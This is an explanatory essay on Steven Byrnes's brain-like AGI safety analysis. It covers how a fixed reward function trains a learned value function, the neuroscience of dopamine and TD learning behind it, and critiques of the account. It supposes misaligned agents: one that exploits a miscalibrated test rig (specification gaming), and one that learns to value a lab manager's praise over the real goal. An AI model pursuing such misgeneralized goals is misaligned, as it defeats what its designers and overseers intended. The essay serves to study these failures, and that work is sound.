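# Innate rewards and learned values in brain-like AGI: how an agent comes to pursue something other than what trained it

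## Reward, value and the design known as brain-like AGI

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, reward is a score for what is happening now, while value is an estimate of future reward, learned from experience.

When a hungry woman walks to a bakery, she eats nothing on the way, so she gets no reward from food, and rain may make her reward slightly negative. The value of the walk is still high because she has bought bread there many times and her brain has learned to expect some at the end. That expectation gets her out of the house before there is any bread to taste. The reward comes when she bites into a roll. If the bakery has closed down, she gets no reward, and the same walk will appeal to her less next week. Learning in which later events correct an earlier estimate is called temporal-difference (TD) learning.

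Some AI safety researchers, especially Steven Byrnes, think this ordinary gap between reward and value would matter a great deal in a kind of machine that nobody has built yet, which Byrnes calls brain-like AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI that can figure things out and get things done across the board, as capable people and groups of people can. "Brain-like" means that it would do so using the brain's main principles of learning and motivation. Programmers would write the machine's reward function by hand, but the machine would learn its value function, and so its sense of what is worth doing, from experience. Byrnes worries that it would pursue whatever its learned values favoured, which might differ from what the reward function rewards and from what the programmers intended.

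Byrnes trained as a physicist and is a Research Fellow at Astera, a foundation in California. He set out the analysis in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), a series of fifteen blog posts, the first half mostly on neuroscience and the second half mostly on AI safety. He revised it in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and in 2025 he also posted it as a 225-page preprint, without journal review. The analysis is one man's synthesis, much discussed in comment threads and still changing.

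### The parts of the agent

The agent has a world model, which is its learned picture of how things are and what follows from what. The model is built from concepts the agent has learned, such as bakery, Tuesday and debt. A component that Byrnes calls the Thought Generator uses the world model to produce thoughts, a term he uses broadly to include memories, perceptions and plans. The senses and existing knowledge limit what the agent can think (someone at a desk in Boston cannot sincerely think that she is scuba-diving off Madagascar), but more than one thought is always available within those limits.

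The learned value function then scores the thought. Byrnes calls this function the valence Thought Assessor, where valence is the signal for how attractive or aversive a thought is. On his account, it is one of perhaps hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict a different innate reaction. One might predict tears, another goosebumps, another a sweet taste. The last part is the reward function, which is fixed and in animals amounts to innate drives such as pain and hunger.

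In the bakery example, the thought "I'll go and get some bread" comes up, and the value function returns a favourable guess. The fixed circuitry can let that guess stand or overrule it using its own information, such as a stabbing pain in the ankle. If the resulting valence is good, the thought stays, leads to follow-up thoughts (keys, coat) and starts to move muscles. If it is bad, another thought replaces it. Over time, the outcomes train the value function's guesses.

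In his halfway report on the series, Byrnes described his picture of human motivation as "a weird variant of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". Most of this design will be familiar to engineers. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence* explains that in actor-critic learning, one model, the actor, holds the policy for choosing actions, while another, the critic, estimates the reward to expect, and the two take turns improving each other. "Model-based" means that the agent can also predict consequences, so it can test a plan in imagination before acting on it. When Byrnes finished the series in May 2022, he listed among its key claims that the safety-relevant aspects of brain-like AGI would have much in common with this family of algorithms.

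Byrnes's design does, however, differ from textbook reinforcement learning in unusual ways. Its critic produces many scores instead of one. Textbook rewards depend on the state of the world and the agent's actions, but Byrnes thinks that rewards in the brain also depend on what the animal is thinking. He describes the brain's algorithm as a variation on known ones that has yet to be invented, so no one can run it to see how it behaves.

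### Two subsystems

Byrnes locates the fixed part and the learned parts in different regions of the brain. His third post, *Two subsystems*, sorts brain regions by whether they "learn from scratch". A region learns from scratch if its outputs are useless to the animal early in life and become useful only through learning, like those of a neural network that starts with random settings. He puts more than 90% of the human brain by volume in this class, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and calls it the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem.

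The genome still has to supply the learning algorithms, their architecture and everything in the Steering Subsystem, so this is not a blank-slate theory. It also differs from the old "triune brain" idea of a lizard brain with newer layers on top, which Byrnes calls rubbish. He holds that the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had simple versions of both subsystems.

The Steering Subsystem contains many species-specific rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, contracting certain muscles in a certain order to vomit, and rewarding the cortex for finding food when the body is short of it. The subsystem is named for the last kind of rule. On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a human's are roughly similar learning machines that receive rewards for different things, so the squirrel gets good at burying nuts and the human at gaining status. Byrnes admits that this example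 is oversimplified. Machine learning is similar in that the same algorithm can master chess or Go depending on the reward signal and the data.

Because of this division, innate circuitry has no direct access to anything the animal has learned, including concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce. Much of the later argument depends on this. Mice, for example, seem to have an innate circuit that makes them run from an expanding dark blob in the upper part of their field of view, which often means a diving bird. The visual cortex could not serve as the detector in that circuit because it learns its patterns from scratch, and the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will end up representing dark blobs, or whether any will. Byrnes argues that this is why the Steering Subsystem has its own crude visual system, the superior colliculus. If learned ideas are to set off innate reactions,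 something has to translate between the two, and the Thought Assessors do this.

According to anatomical measurements collected by Byrnes, the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. These figures suggest that flexible behaviour needs a large telencephalon, but they do not show that the telencephalon starts out empty, and scientists disagree about whether it does. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces the 2026 revision, Byrnes counts the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a probable ally of the view that it does. Among those he says would probably strongly disagree are the evolutionary psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, since they work in traditions that credit the cortex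 with built-in modules.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in the magazine Asterisk, finds the theory attractive but "far from validated in its details". The best support he offers is a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes's theory would predict this, because a store of instincts should need more specialised parts than a general-purpose learner. The evidence is not decisive, because innate knowledge in the cortex might lie in its wiring rather than its cell types. Marblestone's assessment is also not fully independent, since Byrnes thanks him for comments on drafts of the series.

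### Where desires come from

Byrnes goes further and claims that every human desire, including the desire for compassion or justice, comes directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. For example, nobody has an innate circuit for getting out of debt, but a person comes to want it because the learned concept of being out of debt has acquired a positive value, which comes indirectly from the innate drives.

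He has three main arguments, which he repeats in his announcement of the 2026 revision. The first comes from AI. If MuZero, a game-playing program that learns with a model of its game, had a reward function that always returned zero, it would make random moves forever and would certainly not come to pursue justice. The second comes from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as they have for aggression. The third is philosophical. A cortex that only learned to predict its inputs would contain facts about what is, and by Hume's law no set of such facts implies an "ought".

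These arguments are not equally strong. The MuZero case makes it hard to believe that a learning system of this type gets its motivation from nowhere, but it doesn't show that the brain is such a system, which is the point in dispute. The rodent findings are measurements, but Byrnes acknowledges that he only expects them to extend to human ideals. He also acknowledges that many philosophers reject Hume's law.

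If the claim is right, the builders of a brain-like AGI would have to choose its reward function, which evolution set in people. They could write anything into the source code, such as a drive to design better solar cells or to increase a company's bank balance. They might need to include curiosity, at least early in training, because a system that knows nothing needs some reason to explore. Kindness seems optional, and Byrnes cites as evidence high-functioning sociopaths, who seem to lack some of the usual social instincts but still understand the world well. He therefore expects brain-like AGI to have thoroughly non-human motives by default, unless someone works out how human social instincts operate and persuades developers to build them in.

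### Outer and inner alignment

The machine's motives can differ from what the designer wanted either because the reward function doesn't capture the designer's intentions or because the learned value function doesn't match the reward function. *The technical alignment problem*, the tenth post in Byrnes's series, names each of these problems.

An agent is outer-aligned if its reward function gives higher scores when the agent does what the designer intended and lower scores when it does not. It is inner-aligned if, for any plan that comes up, its learned value function reflects the reward that carrying out the plan would bring.

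Suppose a company wants better solar cells and writes a reward function based on the reading from a test rig. If a miscalibrated rig gives high readings for bad cells, the reward function itself is wrong, which is an outer failure. Suppose instead that the rig is accurate, but every good reading during training happened to come with praise from the lab manager, and the agent's value function learned to value the praise. The reward function is then correct but the agent still pursues the wrong thing, which is an inner failure. Other writers often call outer failures specification gaming and inner failures goal misgeneralization. An agent that avoids both has what Byrnes calls intent alignment: it is trying to do what its programmer meant it to try to do. These definitions apply whether or not the programmer's intentions are good. The distinction between inner and outer failures partly breaks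 down for some reward functions, particularly those that respond to the agent's thoughts.

The terms come from a 2019 paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which used them for a different setup, so people who read both literatures can easily get confused. *Inner Alignment*, an unofficial explainer of the paper, describes developers who choose a problem, decide on a space of possible solutions and search it for a good one. The search may find a program that has its own goals, and inner alignment is the question of whether those goals match the objective of the search. The biological analogy is evolution, which searched over genomes and produced whole animals, including their brains and drives.

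Byrnes gives evolution a different role. The genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, including the reward function, and the learning that matters takes place within a single lifetime. "Inner" then refers to a gap between two parts of one agent, the part that issues rewards and the part that predicts them, and the rewards keep training the predictions for as long as the agent runs. In the 2019 setup, by contrast, the search's objective need not appear anywhere inside the finished agent. Byrnes thinks the two usages are more alike than different and defends his borrowing of the terms, with a warning. From here on, the terms have his meanings.

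### A machine nobody has built, and the ones people have

No brain-like AGI exists. Byrnes puts the probability that one sufficiently like his description will eventually arrive at well over 50%. When pressed for a date, he says 5 to 25 years, or maybe more, maybe less. He treats brain-like AGI as a threat to prepare for, much as an earthquake engineer treats earthquakes, and does not recommend that anyone build it.

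In a reply added to his tenth post in January 2026, Byrnes argues that nobody can extrapolate from large language models to brain-like AGI because the two are "profoundly different algorithm classes", which is a reason to study the hypothetical machine separately. Language models follow instructions in a broadly sensible way, and many people take this as a sign that the alignment problem is on its way to being solved. Byrnes writes that these models get their capabilities "overwhelmingly from imitation learning". They learn to predict what people would write and then write it, so human habits, including common sense, pass into their behaviour without a reward function having to specify them. He grants that this has real benefits for alignment, but thinks that such models cannot really work things out beyond the range of what humans have already done. A brain-like agent would not learn by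 that kind of imitation, so he thinks it would have neither the benefit nor the limitation.

If Byrnes is right, a chatbot's behaviour, whether good or bad, is not direct evidence of how dangerous brain-like AGI would be.

The most damaging dissent concerns the forecast. Marblestone reports in Asterisk that many AI researchers think large enough language models may not need the ingredients Byrnes cares about, because their stored knowledge might replace continual learning and their internal sophistication might replace an explicit world model. If so, Marblestone concedes, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Marblestone sympathizes with Byrnes and names no one who holds this view, but the objection is serious. Byrnes's remark about what language models cannot work out dates from January 2026, and the field is moving fast. The objection does not affect the conditional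 question of whether an agent built this way would come to want the wrong things.

Developers train language models with both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the contrast depends on the word "overwhelmingly". Byrnes means his warnings to cover reinforcement-learning agents in general, so the more of a language model's skill comes from reward, the less confident we can be that his argument doesn't apply to it.

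## How innate signals train a learned value function

The temporal-difference rule is short enough to work by hand. Call the agent's present situation s and the next one s′. V(s) is the agent's current estimate of the value of s, and r is the reward it gets on the way to s′. The error in the estimate is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and the agent corrects the estimate by replacing V(s) with

V(s) + αδ

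The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s, made one step later with slightly more information, and δ is the new estimate minus the old one.

Suppose a light comes on, followed by food that gives a reward of 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and assume no reward comes after the food.

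| Meal | Light's value before | Error when the food comes | Light's value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

The light's value rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875 over three meals, and each further meal would close half of the remaining gap to 1. If no food comes the fourth time, δ is 0 − 0.875 and the value drops to 0.4375. The reward function gives the light itself a score of 0 throughout.

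With practice, the error moves from the food to the light. The light comes on without warning, so the value just before it is about 0, and the estimate jumps when the light appears. That jump is the error at the light. By the fourth meal it is 0.875, while the error at the food has shrunk to 0.125.

### Dopamine as the error signal

Dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this. *A Dynamic Affective Core to bind the Contents, Context, and Value* (Kishida and Sands, 2021) reviews recordings that Schultz, Dayan and Montague described in 1997. The monkeys got squirts of juice while individual dopamine neurons were recorded. Before learning, the neurons fired faster when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the experimenters had paired the juice with a signal such as a flash of light, the neurons fired faster at the light and did not react to the juice. When the light came on but no juice followed,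 they fired faster at the light and then went silent when the juice was due. These neurons fire at a steady background rate, so silence can stand for a negative error.

This is the best evidence that brains use something like the TD rule, and Kishida and Sands list later support from rodents and humans. But they also describe human measurements that the formula doesn't fully explain. In one experiment, people bet part of a portfolio on a simulated stock market while researchers measured dopamine release in the striatum, deep in the brain, at least several times a second. When people had bet nearly everything, dopamine rose after better-than-expected results and fell after worse ones. When they had bet less, the response shrank, and with small bets it reversed. Someone who bets little before the market rises makes money but misses out on more, and the dopamine signal seems to combine the actual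 gain with the missed one.

The prediction error δ has no term for outcomes that might have happened but didn't. This is more of a problem for the textbook rule than for Byrnes, who already thinks that reward in the brain depends partly on what the animal is thinking.

### Deferring and overriding

Byrnes keeps the idea of learning from errors but changes the source of the correction. He starts with a "short-term predictor", a learned circuit that predicts a signal a fraction of a second ahead (0.3 seconds in his example) and adjusts itself when the signal arrives. Such a circuit can't predict far ahead by itself, so Byrnes extends its range by connecting it in a loop with the Steering Subsystem. The predictor sends its prediction down, and the Steering Subsystem sends back the signal that will correct it.

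The Steering Subsystem can set that signal in two ways. In defer mode, it returns a copy of the guess. In override mode, it ignores the guess and sends its own signal, based on something like taste or pain. Switching between two separate modes is a simplification, and Byrnes expects a real brain to blend them, perhaps as a weighted average.

In Byrnes's toy example, a predictor suggests how much digestive enzyme the body should make, and the body makes that amount unless innate circuitry overrides the predictor. If the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, the circuitry increases production. If the animal has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come, the circuitry stops production.

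An override teaches the predictor to give the right output just before the override happens. Between overrides, temporal-difference (TD) learning moves each guess towards the one made 0.3 seconds later, which may reflect new information. Together, the two kinds of correction train the predictor to match the next override as soon as anything in the situation indicates what it will be, even if the override is many minutes away.

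If nothing in the situation changes and the Steering Subsystem keeps deferring to the predictor, the predictor's guess always matches the correction and it learns nothing. Byrnes illustrates this with a story from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. He was terrified for about a quarter of an hour, then the fear suddenly vanished and did not return. Byrnes thinks the boy's fear predictors kept giving the same output because nothing around him was changing. He thinks an innate circuit eventually overrode them and reset the boy's heart rate and stress hormones, and that the mismatch retrained the predictors. The story fits the model well, but it is one man's recollection, and Byrnes matched it to the model afterwards.

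A reader of the series pointed out that in defer mode the predictor is in effect checked against its own output, so an output that oscillates with a period of exactly 0.3 seconds would always match itself and count as perfect. Byrnes answered that a fixed function with unchanging inputs has to give an unchanging output. The reader replied that this is true of a mathematical function but not of neurons, which can fire rhythmically on a constant input. Byrnes says he has only run through the algorithm in his head, not simulated it, but is optimistic that he has the general behaviour right.

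### How this differs from the textbook

In the textbook rule, value estimates the sum of all future rewards, with later ones discounted, while in Byrnes's version it estimates only the next override. The two agree for the light and the food because there is only one reward. If the light preceded two bites, each worth 1, the textbook value of the light would approach 2 and Byrnes's would approach 1.

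He prefers his version because stubbing a toe and hurting for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as hurting for 20. He thinks neither version describes the brain exactly, but that his is much closer and that the choice matters little for the larger picture.

The second difference matters more for planning. In a textbook TD system, value moves back one time step per attempt. If a door opened before the light in the example, the door would gain no value from the first meal, because the light had no value yet. With steps of 0.3 seconds, a person would need roughly ten million holidays to learn to look forward to one a month in advance.

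Byrnes answers that the predictor's inputs include concepts, which can stay active for a long time. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active from the bus ride to the restaurant until the first bite. If the bite is good, the predictor can attach value to that idea in a single step, which immediately raises the value it predicts for the bus ride. The speed of learning depends on which of the active concepts gets the credit, and that need not be the right one.

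Byrnes also thinks the brain sometimes switches this learning off. Suppose someone doing maths homework is thinking about taking the square root of both sides of an equation when a phone alarm reminds her of an appointment. The reminder may be welcome or unwelcome, but it isn't evidence about whether taking the square root is a good idea, so the brain does better to skip the update. He calls this "TD learning with sporadic power outages", and he thinks it explains how people can leave a plan partway through and return to it later with their motivation intact.

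### The scorecard

The loop works for any signal the Steering Subsystem can supply, and Byrnes thinks each Thought Assessor is part of such a loop. Together, the Thought Assessors turn any thought, however complicated, into a fixed list of predictions he calls a scorecard. The thought "I'm going to eat candy right now" would score high for a sweet taste and salivation and low for pain. The scorecard also includes an overall valence guess, which is the output of the learned value function.

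Innate rules can use such a list. Unlike a rule about candy, a rule about a predicted sweet taste in a hungry animal could evolve, because the entry for sweet taste is in the same place in every brain.

The Steering Subsystem's final valence, which Byrnes calls the actual valence, also corrects the valence guess. An override can come from the Steering Subsystem's own senses, such as pain, hunger or the sight of a snake. It can also come from another entry on the scorecard, which is how Byrnes explains an experiment on salt-deprived rats. Each entry has its own switch, so the Steering Subsystem can defer to the guess about valence while overriding the guess about goosebumps.

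Because each assessor learns from its own signal, people have only indirect control over the reactions involved. Most people cannot cry at will the way they can wiggle a thumb, but some can do it by imagining kittens shivering in the rain, if the assessor for tears has learned from experience that this idea tends to come before crying. Byrnes takes the fact that such reactions are involuntary as a sign that the brainstem trains them separately. Adam Marblestone came to a related view independently. In Asterisk, he recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution had built many highly specific cost functions to train different parts of the cortex.

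Even an override can come from a thought rather than an event in the outside world. In Byrnes's example, someone lying alone in bed laughs at a funny thought, and the pleasure of laughing counts as an override. Reward in this design is therefore a looser check on the learned values than the score in a video game, which the player cannot change by thinking.

### From a first bite to a plan

Byrnes's worked example is a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, which he ate two years before writing and has wanted again ever since.

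Over his life, his cortex had been building a world model, mostly by predicting what he would sense next. This kind of learning needs no reward, because the next sensory input shows whether a prediction was right. By the day of the cake, the model contained concepts such as cake, forks and himself eating.

Then he took a bite. Signals from the taste buds go to the taste area of the cortex, which is part of the Learning Subsystem, and to a taste centre in the brainstem, which is part of the Steering Subsystem. Innate circuits in the brainstem responded with salivation, hormones, a change in heart rate and strongly positive valence. His Thought Assessors had predicted a milder response. He may have known intellectually that the cake would be good, but Byrnes distinguishes that knowledge, which belongs to the world model, from the visceral expectation that the assessors supply. The Steering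 Subsystem sent corrections, and the assessors adjusted, giving a high value to the concept of himself eating prinsesstårta. This process, called credit assignment, turned an innate reaction to certain tastes into a preference about something in his world model.

The concept is active when he idly muses about the cake, more so when he thinks of a way to get some, and more still when he decides to call the bakery or lifts the fork. Byrnes describes these thoughts as more and more "real". The most real ones tend to come just before eating, and the less real ones tend to come earlier. TD learning therefore gives all of them some value, and gives the most to those closest to eating. Byrnes thinks people learn this general pattern very early in life, so once a new thing becomes attractive, the whole series of thoughts leading to it does too.

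This leads to planning. In defer mode, each move from musing to planning to deciding raises the valence, and each move back lowers it. Thoughts with higher valence tend to replace thoughts with lower valence, so the person gradually moves towards making a workable plan and carrying it out. The learned value keeps him on the telephone even though he gets no cake during the call.

Byrnes says that he has no rigorous model of this last step, and it is the weakest part of the account. A reader pointed out that vividly imagining the cake probably activates the idea of eating it much more strongly than looking up a cash machine to get money for eggs and milk does, although the trip to the cash machine is far more likely to lead to cake. If value depended only on how strongly the idea was activated, people would daydream instead of shopping. Byrnes replied that the cortex must contain some signal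 that separates fantasies from viable plans, since people can tell them apart by introspection, and that the value function would learn to use it. This is reasonable, but it assumes the ability that needs explaining. In January 2026 he rewrote the passage so that it no longer commits to what "realness" is in the brain.

The other entries on the scorecard matter less for long-range planning. Byrnes believes that rodents rely on valence alone for decisions whose results are more than a few seconds away, and that people mostly do too. His exception is ordering a cake for next week while feeling sick. The thought is scored as likely to lead to eating, and the Steering Subsystem, which has information about the nausea, lowers its value. He may order the cake anyway because the learned value outweighs this, or because he thinks of himself as someone with foresight, and that thought has its own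 value.

### Which parts of the anatomy are hypotheses

That dopamine carries something like a prediction error, and that this error adjusts connections from the cortex to the striatum, is a widely held account that predates Byrnes. The rest of the wiring is mostly his own hypothesis. He proposes that:

- the short-term predictors are mainly the principal cells of the striatum and of neighbouring areas, including part of the amygdala;
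- most of this tissue produces the valence guess, while smaller parts, in the amygdala and nearby, hold dozens to hundreds of assessors for bodily reactions such as freezing or releasing stress hormones;
- each assessor's guess goes down to its own target in the Steering Subsystem, and the correction comes back through dopamine neurons;
- the Steering Subsystem switches between deferring and overriding.

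On this view, the genome would wire a small group of amygdala cells to trigger goosebumps in everyone, and what activates those cells would depend on each person's experience.

Byrnes cites some suggestive findings. Lischinsky and colleagues reported in 2023 that two small populations of amygdala cells, distinct from the embryo onwards, respond in very different circumstances and connect to different targets. A 2020 paper by Verharen and colleagues describes dopamine neurons that fire when something unpleasant happens, and four of the five areas they appear to supply are ones where Byrnes places bodily assessors. This makes sense if a scare has to teach the freezing assessor that freezing was right. But none of these experiments tested his scheme, and he says he has no conclusive proof. In 2024 he deleted much of the original anatomy because he had come to think it was wrong. He changed the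 circuit itself much less, which suggests that his case for it never depended mainly on the anatomy.

### Values trained by inference

As an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, dopamine in the lower part of the striatum often climbs steadily, even long after the animal has mastered the task. This has been a problem for the prediction-error account for years, because δ should by then be close to zero throughout the approach.

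In *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, a preprint that the journal eLife published together with its reviews, Priestley and Akam propose that these ramps are prediction errors after all. They distinguish cached values, which are stored estimates built up slowly by TD learning, from inferred values, which the brain works out from its world model. Write C for the cached value and I for the inferred one. Their error is

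δ = r + γ[k·I(s′) + (1 − k)·C(s′)] − C(s)

where k sets how much weight the inferred value gets. The inferred value appears only in the new estimate and not in the old one, because the purpose of the error is to correct the cached value.

In the main simulations, k is 0.5, the world model's estimate of the reward at the goal has a learning rate of 0.50, and cached values have a learning rate of 0.01. After one visit to a goal with a reward of 1, the estimated reward there is 0.5, while the cached values are still close to zero. If we treat them as zero and take γ to be 0.9 for illustration, the errors are about 0.15, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20 as the animal moves into places four, three, two and one steps from the goal. This ramp fades as the cached values catch up.

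In the simulations, cached values became accurate sooner under this rule than under ordinary TD learning, but learning was slower than ordinary TD when inferred values entered both sides of the comparison.

The model also reproduces the pattern of results from several earlier experiments. Guru and colleagues found that ramps in mice running along a track appeared within a few trials, faded with long training, and came back when the rewards moved. Krausz, Comrie and colleagues (2023), in *Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment*, measured dopamine in rats foraging freely in a maze where the rewards kept changing. Finding a reward at a goal raised the next ramp towards that goal, and finding nothing lowered it, even when the rat came back by another route. Ordinary TD learning would have changed values only along the path the rat had just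 taken.

Separate evidence shows that inference affects dopamine signals. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016) taught rats that one neutral cue goes with another, and then that one of the two predicts a reward. The other cue had never come with a reward, so any value it had must have come from inference. The dopamine neurons' prediction errors reflected both this inferred value and cached value. In a commentary, *The expanding role of dopamine*, Doll and Daw (2016) concluded that these neurons have a more sophisticated role in predicting reward than researchers had thought.

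The ramp model is less secure. Priestley and Akam made no new recordings and have not revised the preprint. The three reviewers liked the idea, but one noted that ordinary TD learning, with a suitable description of the situation, already explains an experiment in which mice were teleported along a virtual corridor. The same reviewer asked why the fast learning rate falls from 0.50 to 0.10 in the rat maze simulation, a change the preprint doesn't justify. Another doubted that the model could explain why ramps are common in navigation but not in simple conditioning. In a 2025 conference poster, *Dopamine ramps encode discounted future value on a moment-by-moment basis*, de Jong, Liang and Lammel prefer the rival reading that a ramp is the value itself, not an error.

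If inferred values do train cached ones, both reward and an animal's own beliefs shape its learned values. Byrnes's defer mode has a similar effect, because the learning system's later guess corrects its earlier one. In a machine that learned in either way, a mistaken belief about where to find reward could become a stored value before any reward had confirmed it, and would stay until experience removed it.

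### Does the brain represent value at all?

Byrnes holds that the only practical way to make good decisions with foresight is to reduce everything to a single number for overall goodness. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain does not do this by default, either in the orbitofrontal cortex (the area behind the eyes where many researchers place it) or anywhere else. They use "value" narrowly, to mean the worth of a single item, measured on one scale for apples, cars and free time and independent of what else is on offer. This is closer to r than to V in the notation above.

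Part of their case is that people can choose without such a number. Someone deciding between an orange and a car only needs to know whether she is thirsty or has somewhere to go. In many successful models of choice, people compare options one feature at a time and stop when one option wins. This can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single scale of worth allows.

The recordings are also ambiguous. Tremblay and Schultz's 1999 study, the first to report value neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, found that the response to an item was weak when the alternative was better and strong when the alternative was worse. That looks like a preference between the two items rather than a separate value for each. Hayden and Niv propose testing whether neurons respond to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice as they do to one offer of 0.2 ml, a stricter test that they say nobody had yet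 run.

Hayden and Niv suggest that brains may instead learn policies, meaning tendencies to act, directly. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, a learner of this kind can end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always picks one of the best actions, but its weights don't show what each action is worth. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to pick the losing one. They had learned to pick it in its original pair, and the habit carried over to a choice where it was the worse option. Hayden and Niv accept that such context effects can also come from a brain that does compute values but rescales them to fit the options at hand.

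The most basic part of the safety argument still holds. In the version of actor-critic learning that they favour, a critic scores situations rather than individual options, and its errors still train the actor. What the agent has learned can therefore still differ from what the reward function rewards. The Palminteri experiment measured such a difference in people, and its result can be explained without a value for each option. Inner alignment would need a new definition, because Byrnes's compares the value assigned to a plan with the reward the plan would bring. A new definition could instead compare the plans the agent tends to choose with the plans that would bring the most reward.

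Byrnes's account of decisions could also hold with some changes. He thinks people usually consider one option and then another, and keep the second only if it seems better. Hayden and Niv cite recordings that somewhat resemble this. When animals saw two offers in turn, activity in several frontal areas tracked the value of the first, then the difference in value between the two. A signal that only indicated whether a thought was better than the last one might be enough for this process.

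The more specific predictions are harder to defend. In the cake story, a stored value belongs to a concept, and any new plan that involves the concept inherits some of that value. If the brain holds only tendencies to pick one familiar option over another, a new plan has no stored value to inherit, and it is much harder to predict what an agent would do with a plan it had never considered. Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, and it may well need to when weighing an unfamiliar plan, but they offer no evidence on that point. An engineer could still give a machine an explicit value function, as the builders of many game-playing programs have done, but the reason to expect one would then be engineering practice rather than evidence from the brain.

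## Why learned values, rather than reward, are said to choose the plan

A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Many people take this to mean that a trained agent looks for whatever will bring it the most reward. Byrnes thinks a brain-like agent would do something else, and most of his argument comes from the order in which things happen:

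1. The agent has to choose a plan before the reward for that plan arrives.
2. Its choice therefore rests on a prediction of how good the plan will turn out to be.
3. A learned function makes that prediction, using the concepts that the plan involves.
4. Past rewards have therefore shaped whatever does the choosing, but the reward this plan would bring takes no part in the choice.

The claims that the choice comes before the reward and that an agent with foresight needs predictions are hard to deny. The claim that a learned function makes those predictions is easier to dispute, because an agent might instead work out what a plan would lead to and apply its own fixed reward function to the imagined result. The reward function would then determine the choice.

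Byrnes argues in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) that the brain's wiring prevents reward from choosing plans directly. Innate circuits cannot read learned concepts, so they get information about the future only through the Thought Assessors, apart from direct clues such as the smell of nearby food. In a machine, whether reward could choose plans directly would depend on what the designers built.

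### Knowing that heroin feels good

Someone who has never taken heroin may be quite sure, correctly, that it would feel wonderful and still not want any, because her learned value function has had no experience of the drug to learn from. This is the same gap between knowing and visceral expectation as in the cake example.

Byrnes gives a similar example from his own life. He is confident that cocaine would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels mostly neutral about the thought of taking it. Reading neuroscience papers about what cocaine does to dopamine hasn't changed this. He notes that people get addicted to cocaine by using it, not by reading about it.

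Refusing heroin is a good illustration, but it isn't strong evidence. A person who refuses it usually also expects withdrawal, debt and misery, so an agent that maximized its reward over a lifetime might refuse it too. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether the person feels any pull towards the drug before thinking about the consequences. Byrnes says he feels almost none, but he is one person reporting on his own mind. Also, every addict took the drug for a first time, so something other than experience of it, perhaps curiosity or friends, must be able to make it attractive.

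### How far ahead the reward function gets a say

A planning program can combine predicted rewards with a learned value. If it looks H steps ahead, it can score a plan like this:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴV(s_H)

Here r₁ to r_H are the rewards it predicts for the H steps, s_H is the state it expects to end in, and V(s_H) is that state's learned value. As before, γ is the discount factor. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) describes planning as searching a tree of possible futures, with an estimated value at the end of each branch.

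With no discounting (γ = 1), suppose a plan gives the agent a reward of −1 at each of three steps and leads to a state with a learned value of 5. The plan scores −3 + 5 = 2 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent goes ahead. But if the learned value is wrong, and the only reward still to come after those steps is 1, the agent's total is −3 + 1 = −2. The agent expected to gain 2 and lost 2 instead, entirely because of the error in the learned value.

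Now suppose the reward of 1 arrives on the fourth step, and the agent correctly gives the state after it a value of 0. Suppose also that temporal-difference learning has spread the same mistake to the earlier states, so their values are too high as well.

| Steps ahead (H) | Predicted rewards | Learned value at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | 5 | 2 |
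| 4 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Looking three steps ahead instead of one makes no difference here. The agent avoids the mistake only when it looks far enough ahead to see that the thing it overvalues doesn't lead to reward. Discounting also weakens the learned value as H, the number of steps the agent looks ahead, grows. With γ at 0.9, the learned value counts for 73% of its size three steps out and only 12% twenty steps out. With a longer H, the choice of plan therefore depends more on the reward function and less on the learned value.

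Planning with a very large horizon H takes a lot of computation. With ten options at each step, there are a thousand three-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans. The extra steps also help only if the agent predicts the future correctly and knows what reward its reward function would assign to it. If the agent has only learned to predict its rewards, the reward terms r can be wrong in the same way as the learned value V.

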